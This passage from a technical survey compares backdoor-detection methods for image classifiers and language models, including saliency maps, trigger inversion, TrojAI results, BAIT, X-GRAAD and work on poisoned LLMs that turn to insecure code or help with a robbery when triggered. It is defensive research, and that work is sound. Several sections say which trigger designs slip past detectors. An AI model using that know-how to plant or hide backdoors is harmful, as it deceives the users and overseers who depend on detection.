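| Moving patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large patch | No | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| Faint blend over the whole image | No | Yes | Only if strong enough | Yes |
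| Frequency-based pattern | No | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| Different trigger for each image | Varies | No | Varies | Varies |
| Ordinary object | Yes | Varies | Yes | No |

A trigger that violates an assumption weakens only the methods that rely on that assumption. For example, a patch whose position varies between images stays in the same place in every noisy copy of one image, so SmoothGrad can still mark it in a suspicious photograph. But averaging saliency maps over different photographs spreads the patch's saliency across many positions, as in the earlier example with 100 possible positions.

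### Triggers that cover much of the image

Suppose the trigger's gradient has length $G$, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and $m$ pixels share it equally. Each pixel then has a gradient of $G/\sqrt m$. A gradient spread over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image is about 11 times fainter at each pixel than one of the same length in a nine-pixel patch. On a 224-by-224 image, it is about 75 times fainter.

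The object's gradient stays the same, so the object can look brighter than the trigger in the saliency map even if the model is just as sensitive to the trigger as before. Averaging over more noisy copies or more images won't fix this, because averaging treats each pixel separately. This may be why a translucent trigger over the whole image only just passed NeuronInspect's cut-off. Large patches have a milder form of the same problem.

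Frequency-based triggers are also spread out, but they may be compact in another description of the image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, writes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. Changing the strength of one wave changes almost every pixel, so a trigger made of a few waves looks diffuse on a heat map. If $z=Cx$ is the transformed image and $C$ is the orthogonal DCT matrix, then

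$$\nabla_z y = C\,\nabla_x y.$$

An inspector can therefore transform an existing gradient map to see which frequencies matter, provided they keep the signs. This helps only if the trigger uses few frequencies.

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined the images themselves and found strong high-frequency traces from all eight kinds of trigger they studied. A patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. They trained a classifier on the DCTs of clean images and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. The classifier caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, without using the suspect model or any examples of the triggers in the test.

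The classifier does need clean images that resemble those under inspection. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on German traffic signs, it caught 99.6% of images with a white square, but its overall accuracy was 68%. Half of the test images were clean, so it must have wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean images.

They also designed smooth triggers that leave no high-frequency traces. They say that methods that reconstruct a trigger from the model often fail on these triggers, because the methods are designed for attacks that paste a local patch onto the image.

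### Faint triggers

A trigger too faint for a person to see can still survive noise, because the model can add up small changes across many pixels. Suppose the model detects a pattern $p$ with a weighted sum whose weights are proportional to $p$. If the weights are scaled so that the full trigger changes the sum by $\|p\|_2$, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $\tau$. The trigger's margin over the noise is therefore $\|p\|_2/\tau$.

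*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the trigger sizes of ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, $\|p\|_2$ is 4.92 for a blended picture, 2.84 for a small patch and 0.525 for BppAttack, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels and changes them by at most about 2% of their range. With noise of 0.1, the lowest that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the margins are about 49, 28 and 5.

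Real networks seem to need a larger margin than an ideal detector. Sun and Kolter's nine-pixel trigger has a size of 3.08, and its success rate fell to 40% at a noise level of 0.5, where its margin is about 6. If BppAttack needs a similar margin, noise of 0.1 would disable it in many copies, and the average map would mostly reflect the model's behavior without a working trigger. The blended picture should survive the noise, but because its gradient is spread over the whole image, the speckle left after averaging 50 copies could still hide it.

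Reducing the noise preserves the genuine features along with a faint trigger, so the inspector loses the advantage that Sun and Kolter gained from the noise.

### Triggers that vary or look ordinary

Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that use a generator network to make a new trigger for each image. Suppose each image's map contains a trace of its own trigger, and these traces are unrelated but equally strong. The signed average of $n$ traces is then about $1/\sqrt n$ as strong as a single trace, or a tenth as strong for 100 images, whereas a fixed trigger would keep its full strength. Taking absolute values first would stop the traces from cancelling, but would leave only a diffuse signal spread over all the places where the triggers appear.

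The paste test fails as well, because a trigger made for one image may do nothing on another. Abbasi and colleagues say that methods for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but work less well against triggers that depend on the image. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, causes a related problem because the pixels it changes depend on where the picture has edges, even if the warp is always the same. The warp has no visible effect on a uniform background.

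Triggers that are ordinary objects pose a different problem, because the map may mark them correctly without making the inspector suspicious. The survey's examples include sunglasses, T-shirts and reflections. If glasses trigger a backdoor in a face-recognition model, a bright spot around the eyes looks like evidence that the model is using facial features. Averaging over aligned portraits would not separate the glasses from the eyes, because both stay in the same place. Pasting the glasses onto other faces could show that they control the model's output, but natural triggers do the same in clean models.

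Abbasi and colleagues report that triggers made from real objects can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

### Triggers that are hard to see but easy to find inside the model

Tajalli and colleagues measured how much evidence each attack leaves in the differences between clean and triggered images, in the internal features the model computes from those images, and in the neurons and weights through which the backdoor works. They ranked every version of every attack within each image collection, then averaged the ranks. In the table, 0 means the least evidence and 1 the most.

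| Attack | Image | Internal features | Neurons and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Rounded pixel values (BppAttack) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Patches designed to blend in with clean features (Adap-Patch) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Optimised trigger, with training that spreads the backdoor over the network (Grond) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

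BppAttack left the least evidence in the image but a good deal inside the model. None of the ten attacks left the least evidence in the image, the neurons and the weights at once. Within each collection, the average rank correlation between measures of the image and measures of the neurons and weights was −0.28, so triggers that were harder to see tended to be slightly easier to find in the neurons and weights.

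This is encouraging for methods like BAN that test a model's neurons, but it doesn't make a heat map more useful. Tajalli and colleagues didn't test heat maps, and most of their measures require the trigger or the poisoned images. With the weights alone, an inspector could compute only one of them, an estimate of how strongly each channel can affect the next layer.

A backdoor may also leave little evidence because it doesn't work. In one version, BppAttack's success rate was 1%. But when Tajalli and colleagues removed attacks with success rates below 60% or 80%, the attack that left the least evidence in each place stayed the same.

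### Averaging gradients over poisoned training images

An inspector who has the training data can average heat maps that actually contain the trigger. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, do this without needing any images that they know to be clean. They train small networks on the suspect data, which are simple enough to learn the trigger more easily than the images' real content. For each class, the method then works as follows:

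1. Take the 20 images that a small network assigns to the class most confidently, since these are likely to be poisoned.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit minus its strongest rival's, average it over the 20 images, and find the brightest pixel.
3. Compare that pixel's gradients in these images with its gradients in the least confident images of the class. If the two sets look alike, clear the class.
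4. Otherwise, keep the pixels that have a large average gradient and vary little across the 20 images.
5. Paste the resulting pattern onto images from other classes, and discard it if it rarely changes the network's answer.
6. Train a detector for the pattern and use it to find the poisoned images.

Step 4 depends on the trigger staying in one place. If the attacker mixes the original pixel $x$ with a fixed trigger value $p$ at opacity $\alpha$, then

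$$\operatorname{Var}\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha p\big)=(1-\alpha)^2\operatorname{Var}(x).$$

An opaque trigger removes all the variance, but one at 10% opacity leaves 81% of it, so its pixels hardly stand out.

The next table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that the method flags. In the "one target" experiments, the trigger always leads to the same class. In the "all-to-all" experiments, every class is a target and has a trigger in its own position.

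| Opacity | Variance left | CIFAR-10, one target | CIFAR-10, all-to-all | Tiny ImageNet, one target | Tiny ImageNet, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.3 | 93.6 | 99.0 | 66.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 98.7 | 91.7 | 98.1 | 42.6 |
| 20% | 64% | 96.9 | 72.1 | 93.6 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 81% | 93.3 | 56.2 | 83.1 | 0 |

The method does well at 10% opacity with one target, so faintness alone doesn't explain the low scores. The number of examples probably matters too. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 5,000 images in the one-target attack but only 500 per class in the all-to-all attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the numbers are 10,000 and 50 per class. Aseervatham and colleagues extract patterns from a fifth of the data, which would contain only about ten poisoned images per class in the Tiny ImageNet all-to-all attack, so at least half of the 20 images in step 1 would be clean. The one-target averages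 also include two larger triggers that the all-to-all tests leave out.

One of those larger triggers is an opaque cartoon cat that spans the whole image. The method scored 99.9 or higher on it with both datasets, so averaging can work on large triggers if the averaged images contain them.

For faint all-to-all triggers, the rival method AGPD did better, scoring 70.7 on CIFAR-10 and 20.8 on Tiny ImageNet at 10% opacity. It also needs the suspect training data and ten clean images per class.

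Moving triggers remain a problem even with the training data. Suppose an opaque white patch appears equally often in four separate positions, and a pixel in one of them normally has a mean brightness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625. In the poisoned images, the pixel's variance rises to $0.75\times0.0625+0.25\times0.75\times0.5^2\approx0.094$, so step 4 would tend to reject the pixel. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest, as future work, first grouping the poisoned images by trigger position.

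Attackers can also put a weaker trigger in the training data than the one they later use to activate the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues measured one blending attack whose trigger has a size of 2.63 in the CIFAR-10 training images and 4.97 when the attacker uses it.

### How trigger inversion did in TrojAI

Trigger inversion doesn't need the suspect training data, although it usually needs some clean images. Reese and colleagues report results from 17 TrojAI rounds between 2020 and 2024, which covered images, text, games and malware detection. The best team's AUC was at least 0.91 in every round except an image-classification round in 2022 (0.86) and one on network traffic (0.71).

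These figures make inversion look somewhat more effective than it was. The list covers only the rounds in which the methods were used successfully, a little more than half of the programme. It also includes the two lava games, where SRI's detector probably combined Jacobians instead of searching for a trigger.

A good AUC doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities either. TrojAI also scored detectors on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes; lower is better. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. In August 2020, Purdue's inversion method scored 0.34, but Indiana University's scored 6.19.

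Inversion also worked for object detection, where Reese and colleagues say triggers usually don't stand out on attribution maps. Purdue's inversion method reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds.

Inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, meaning that it makes a simple change to what the model computes. A tint can meet this condition even though it changes every pixel, but a trigger that differs for each image may not. Reese and colleagues add that inversion can struggle when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger resembles harmless content.

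An attacker might also make the trigger fragile, so that it works only in its exact form. Reese and colleagues analyse the distance between a backdoored model's task and the ordinary task. A trigger that tolerates small changes works on more inputs, which tends to increase this distance. A fragile trigger would keep the two tasks closer, but it might fail in different light or from another angle.

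### Testing an image without a heat map

Attackers can also train models to produce misleading explanations. An inspector with a suspicious image can avoid this problem by changing parts of the image and watching the model's output.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a detector that divides an image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model. TRIM replaces each region in turn with plausible content and runs the suspect model on the result. If the predicted class changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. It then replaces all such regions together and classifies the image again. TRIM needs the suspect model's predictions, but no training data, clean images or access to the model's weights.

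Removing a stop sign would also change the answer, so TRIM skips regions above a certain size. This protects the main object, but TRIM then misses large trigger patches and can still flag a small genuine feature. If an image contains two triggers that can each produce the target class, TRIM may miss both, because removing either one leaves the other working.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that, in its best results, TRIM cut attack success to 1.16% and kept clean accuracy at 87.87%. They also say it handles blended triggers, but this may apply only to patterns blended into part of an image, because a faint pattern over the whole image has no outline for the segmentation model to find.

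*BackdoorIDS* doesn't need to find a region. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and masks the squares one by one in random order until three-quarters are masked. At each step it records the embedding, the vector that an image encoder produces. It multiplies the average distance between the first five embeddings by a preset factor to get a radius, then uses that radius to cluster the whole sequence. If there is more than one cluster, the image probably contains a trigger.

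The embeddings of a clean image should drift gradually as the picture disappears. With a trigger, the early embeddings are almost identical, so the radius is very small and the later jump forms a second cluster. The test benefits from the switch-like response that flattens a gradient, and it doesn't require the trigger to be compact. It needs only the image and the encoder, not training data or clean images.

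Across five backdoored encoders, the test caught between 82.75% and 97% of triggered images. It caught 97% in an encoder that supplies a language model with visual information, where the trigger covered the whole image. Two rival methods caught 41% and 7% of the same images. The 82.75% figure partly reflects a weak attack, as only about half of the triggered images that the test missed fooled the model. All five encoders had triggers with a fixed pattern, so the results don't extend to triggers that change with each image.

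False alarms occur on 17% to 28% of clean images. In the whole-image test, 5% of the images contained the trigger, so only about 18% of the flagged images contained it. On another encoder, a vision transformer with a patch trigger, a coarser 8 × 8 grid reduced the false alarm rate from 25.76% to 6.67%, but also reduced the detection rate from 95.84% to 86.4%. With triggers in 5% of images, this would raise the share of flagged images that contain one from about 16% to 41%.

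## Does the same approach work on text and language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An inspector can darken a pixel by 1%, but can only replace one token with another, not change it slightly. The inspector therefore has to take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token.

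If token $k$ has the embedding $e_k$, the length of the gradient, $\|\partial y/\partial e_k\|_2$, gives one saliency value per token. The direction is informative too. Swapping the token for one with embedding $e'$ changes the class score by roughly

$$(e'-e_k)^\top\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_k}.$$

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is usually a large change. In the two-feature model, a trigger word is either absent ($t=0$) or present ($t=2$), and its gradient is nearly zero in both cases. Deleting the word and running the model again would show the full 10-point drop. Deletion is also easier than with images, because a 20-word review needs only 20 extra runs and the gaps don't have to be filled in.

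### Noise and averaging without pixels

An inspector can apply SmoothGrad to text by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings. In the base version of BERT, a widely used text model, each embedding has 768 numbers, so noise with standard deviation $\tau$ moves it by about $\tau\sqrt{768}\approx 28\tau$. The noisy embedding almost never matches a real word's embedding, and the noise level is as hard to choose as it is for images.

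The alternative is to drop words at random and compare the copies that keep word $k$ with those that don't:

$$I_k=\mathbb E[y\mid k\text{ kept}]-\mathbb E[y\mid k\text{ dropped}].$$

Suppose a three-word trigger adds 10 points only when all three words are present, and each copy drops each word with probability one half. The other two trigger words both survive in a quarter of the copies, so each trigger word scores 2.5. An ordinary word that always adds 2 points scores 2.

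This works because the review already contains the trigger. In a clean review, random insertions would have to produce the trigger phrase by chance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible phrases of $k$ tokens, which is 27 trillion for three tokens.

Text also has no fixed location comparable to the bottom right corner of an image. In tests reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect on the response. Averaging saliency scores by position would therefore blur the trigger. An inspector can instead average each token's scores wherever it appears, but this requires texts that contain the token.

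### A review with "awful" and "tq" in it

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels this review negative: "The title is awful, but I loved every minute of this tq film." Both "awful" and the meaningless "tq" have large gradients. To see how an inspector could tell them apart, suppose the negative logit minus the positive logit is the sum of 2 from "awful", 10 from "tq" and −3 from the rest of the review. The total is 9, so the model answers "negative".

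| Check | "awful" | "tq" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | The score falls to 7, still negative | The score falls to −1, so the answer becomes positive |
| Add it to other positive reviews | Flips only those that score above −2 | Flips all those that score above −10 |
| Replace it with something similar | "Terrible" has much the same effect | "Tz" has no effect |
| Put "not" in front of it | The effect weakens or reverses | The effect stays the same |

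Deletion can mislead an inspector who looks only at the label. In a genuinely negative review, deleting "tq" leaves the label unchanged, although the score still drops by 10. Adding the word to other reviews is the textual version of the paste test and has the same weakness, because in a clean model the name of an actor who appeared in many bad films might also flip many reviews. The last two rows therefore check whether the effect fits the word's meaning.

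Li and colleagues build a similar check into a search for triggers. For each candidate phrase $z$ and target class $t$, they minimise

$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z).$$

$M_t$ is low when adding the phrase to reviews from other classes makes the model confidently classify them as $t$. $K_t$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal response to the phrase and its response to genuine reviews of class $t$. "Magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive", but the model's internal response to it also resembles its response to genuine positive reviews, so $K_t$ penalises it. Li and colleagues also exclude about 3,000 tokens per class that the original model strongly associates with that sentiment.

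The search ranks single tokens without using gradients, keeps the best 20, and extends them to phrases of up to three tokens. Li and colleagues tested it on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, five of which had the trigger "Tell me seriously." In all five, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens. The full phrase came first or second in the two models whose three-token results they list. In one of these, the close variants "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" came next.

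The detection scores separated the five true cases from the other 15 combinations of model and class. But one trigger phrase and ten models are too few to set a cut-off that would work elsewhere. The penalty would also hinder the inspector if an attacker chose a word that suits the target class. Li and colleagues think an attacker would avoid such words because they are easy to detect.

### X-GRAAD

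Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use gradients to find a trigger in a suspicious text. Their method, X-GRAAD, combines them with attention:

1. Average the attention weights over all layers and heads. Let $\bar a_{jk}$ be the average weight from token $j$ to token $k$, and add these up over $j$ to get the total attention that token $k$ receives, $A_k$.
2. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each token's embedding, and let $g_k$ be its length.
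3. Give each token the score

$$s_k=(A_k-\bar A)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar g$ are averages over the tokens in the text.

4. Take the highest token score as the anomaly score of the whole text.
5. If it exceeds a threshold, corrupt the most suspicious token or tokens by inserting or replacing one or two characters at random, then classify the text again.

The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so $\bar A$ is always 1. Suppose "tq" and "awful" both have gradients four times the average. If "tq" receives attention of 5, it scores $(5-1)\times4=16$, while "awful" with attention of 1.5 scores 2. A token with average attention scores zero, however large its gradient. The score therefore relies heavily on attention to separate the trigger from a genuine feature. In an ablation on news articles, the combined score left a lower attack success rate than attention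 or gradients alone.

Unlike SmoothGrad's noise, the random characters are meant to break a trigger that the gradient and attention have already located, for instance by turning "tq" into "tqx". The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean validation texts, so the method should alter about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, a compact model whose text-level scores tend to be lower, Das and colleagues use the 65th percentile, which means altering about 35%.

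They tested five text classifiers on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, and on AG's News, a set of news articles in four categories. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf", "mn" and "tq". The BadNets attack poisoned 10% of the training data. RIPPLES poisoned 50% and also adjusted how the model represents the poisoned texts. The LWS attack learns which words to substitute.

Das and colleagues compared X-GRAAD with five defences. ONION removes words that make a sentence improbable, and RAP perturbs the input. The other three change the model. Ordinary fine-tuning retrains it on clean data, MEFT adds a penalty meant to make it unlearn the backdoor, and PURE removes suspicious attention heads. The attack success rates below, where lower is better, are averages of their results over the three attacks and three datasets.

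| Model | ONION | RAP | Fine-tuning | MEFT | PURE | X-GRAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| DistilBERT | 12.8% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 56.4% | 1.7% |
| ALBERT | 11.9% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 49.3% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 38.0% | 87.6% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 33.7% | 6.4% |
| DeBERTa | 11.1% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 69.0% | not tested | 18.4% |

X-GRAAD did best on four of the five models. On DeBERTa it did worse than ONION, and BadNets attacks on news articles still succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% under ONION. X-GRAAD kept accuracy on clean texts above 88% in 43 of the 45 combinations. Its lowest accuracy was 81.5%, on ALBERT under the LWS attack on SST-2, where every other defence kept at least 91%.

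X-GRAAD also cut the attack's success rate to 0.3% on a BERT model poisoned during its original training, before it was adapted to film reviews. In a timing test on BERT, X-GRAAD took 44 to 50 seconds, while PURE took more than 1,600.

The zeros for BERT are surprising because a model that is about 92% accurate on SST-2 should misclassify a few positive reviews as negative even without a trigger, and the usual attack success rate includes those errors. Das and colleagues may have left out reviews that the model already got wrong, but they don't say so.

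ONION stops most of the attacks without using the suspect classifier's internals, because "tq" is an improbable word in any review. Like the edge detector in Casper and colleagues' image tests, it shows that these triggers are conspicuous even without a saliency map.

### Phrases, styles and lengths

Das and colleagues tested no natural phrases or styles, so it is unknown how well X-GRAAD would work against them. With a phrase such as "Tell me seriously", the attention and gradient would probably be spread over several tokens, which would lower the maximum. Corrupting one word might still break the trigger, unless the model has learned to respond to part of the phrase. Li and colleagues' results suggest that "seriously" alone had a considerable effect on their models.

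Triggers based on style are harder to handle. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers made by rewriting a sentence in a particular style while keeping its meaning, and others made by giving it a particular grammatical structure. Neither kind has a single odd token to corrupt. Like a tint over a whole image, they are spread across the sentence, so changing a character or two would probably leave the style intact.

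*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor with no trigger word, which activates when the text exceeds a certain length. On an ordinary backdoor, integrated gradients correctly concentrated on the planted "cf". On the length backdoor, they highlighted the tokens around and after the point where the text passed that length. An inspector who read that map literally would suspect words that aren't triggers. The paper uses the maps only as a source of ideas and finds the cause by making controlled changes to the input.

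### Searching for triggers in text classifiers

Gradients have been more useful for trigger inversion, once researchers found a way to move smoothly between words. Reese and colleagues describe two methods that Purdue's team used in TrojAI. Both replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary,

$$e=\sum_i p_iE_i,\qquad p_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i p_i=1,$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. The search can then adjust the weights $p$ by following the gradient. The difficulty is getting back from a mixture to a word, since a blend of 30,000 words may flip the model's answer although none of them does so alone.

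One of the methods, DBS, computes the weights with a softmax whose temperature controls how concentrated they are. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one word, but also makes the search likely to get stuck. DBS therefore changes the temperature during the search and gradually settles on a word. The other method, PICCOLO, takes the words with the most weight and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to their presence, without trying to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored.

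These models choose from a few labels, but a generative language model can produce any text, so the inspector doesn't know which output to search for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the quantity being optimised then swings so sharply that the search settles on neither the trigger nor the output.

### BAIT and the perfect scores

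BAIT, also from Purdue's team, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. An attacker who wants a fixed reply trains the model on that reply many times, so each token in the reply strongly predicts the next. Suppose the planted reply is "Click this link for more information". If the inspector asks for a list of rivers and forces the answer to begin with "Click", a backdoored model will tend to continue with "this link", even without the trigger.

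BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to a set of harmless prompts. A token that begins the planted reply should lead to the same continuation with high probability whatever the prompt, while other tokens should lead to varied continuations. Because the number of prompts is limited, BAIT follows several likely continuations at each step and drops those for which the model's predictions are too uncertain.

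The method recovers the reply but not the trigger, so the inspector has no trigger to test in other prompts. The reply can still be good evidence that a backdoor was planted. One of the test targets was a command to delete a news database, which a clean model has little reason to give in answer to unrelated questions.

Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods, several of which follow gradients. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites the same averages for 153 models, presumably from a later version of the test.

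In TrojAI's 2024 language-model round, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00. So did SRI's Memorization Scores. For two pieces of text, $a$ and $b$, the score compares how often a model produces both with how often it would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{score}=p(a,b)\,\big[\log p(a,b)-\log p(a)-\log p(b)\big].$$

A high score suggests an unusual sequence that the model has memorised. Neither method uses input gradients.

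The same report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers are subtler, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT avoids the first problem because it needs one starting point per vocabulary token instead of one per possible phrase. It doesn't address the second, since the TrojAI models that Reese and colleagues describe had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and outputs. The report's claim is compatible with BAIT if "traditional" means searching through possible inputs, but "obsolete" is too strong for backdoors with a fixed reply.

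The competition also admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later took the four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. This test had only 12 models, so it gives a poor estimate of the size of the drop. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

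BAIT's assumption of a fixed reply also doesn't hold for other attacks. A model trained to write insecure code when a trigger is present will write different code for each request, so there may be no single continuation for BAIT to find.

### What TrojAI learned about natural triggers in language models

Despite its title, the TrojAI report's section "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" measures attention in models with planted triggers. In a poisoned version of LLaMA-2, the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" made the model agree to help rob a bank, and the trigger's seven tokens together received a large share of the attention. This is weaker evidence than the same share on a single token would be. Full stops and the labels that mark each speaker's turn also drew a lot of attention, with or without the trigger.

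A comparison using Gemma-2 is more convincing. Reese and colleagues gave the same prompts to a clean model, a model with the trigger "thick" and a model with the trigger "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. The comparison used only five prompts per trigger, and an inspector would rarely have a clean model for comparison.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones, and suggest repeating the analysis on models with natural trojans. Until someone does, the attention results don't show whether a natural trigger in a language model would look different from a planted one.

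### Reconstructing triggers in generative models

In 2026, methods for finding triggers in generative models relied mainly on generated text and internal activity, not on input gradients. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner searches these examples for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

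This depends on the model having memorised something it will repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor activated by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the fourth book's title, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor.

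Other researchers start from a known trigger and trace its effect through the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch language when they meet a planted trigger. They used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that most strongly encode the output language. Three to six heads appeared in both groups (an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as shared heads divided by all distinct heads). A trigger can therefore work largely through components that the model needs for its ordinary task, so a map of important heads would not separate the trigger from that task.

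*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the same kind of backdoor with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.
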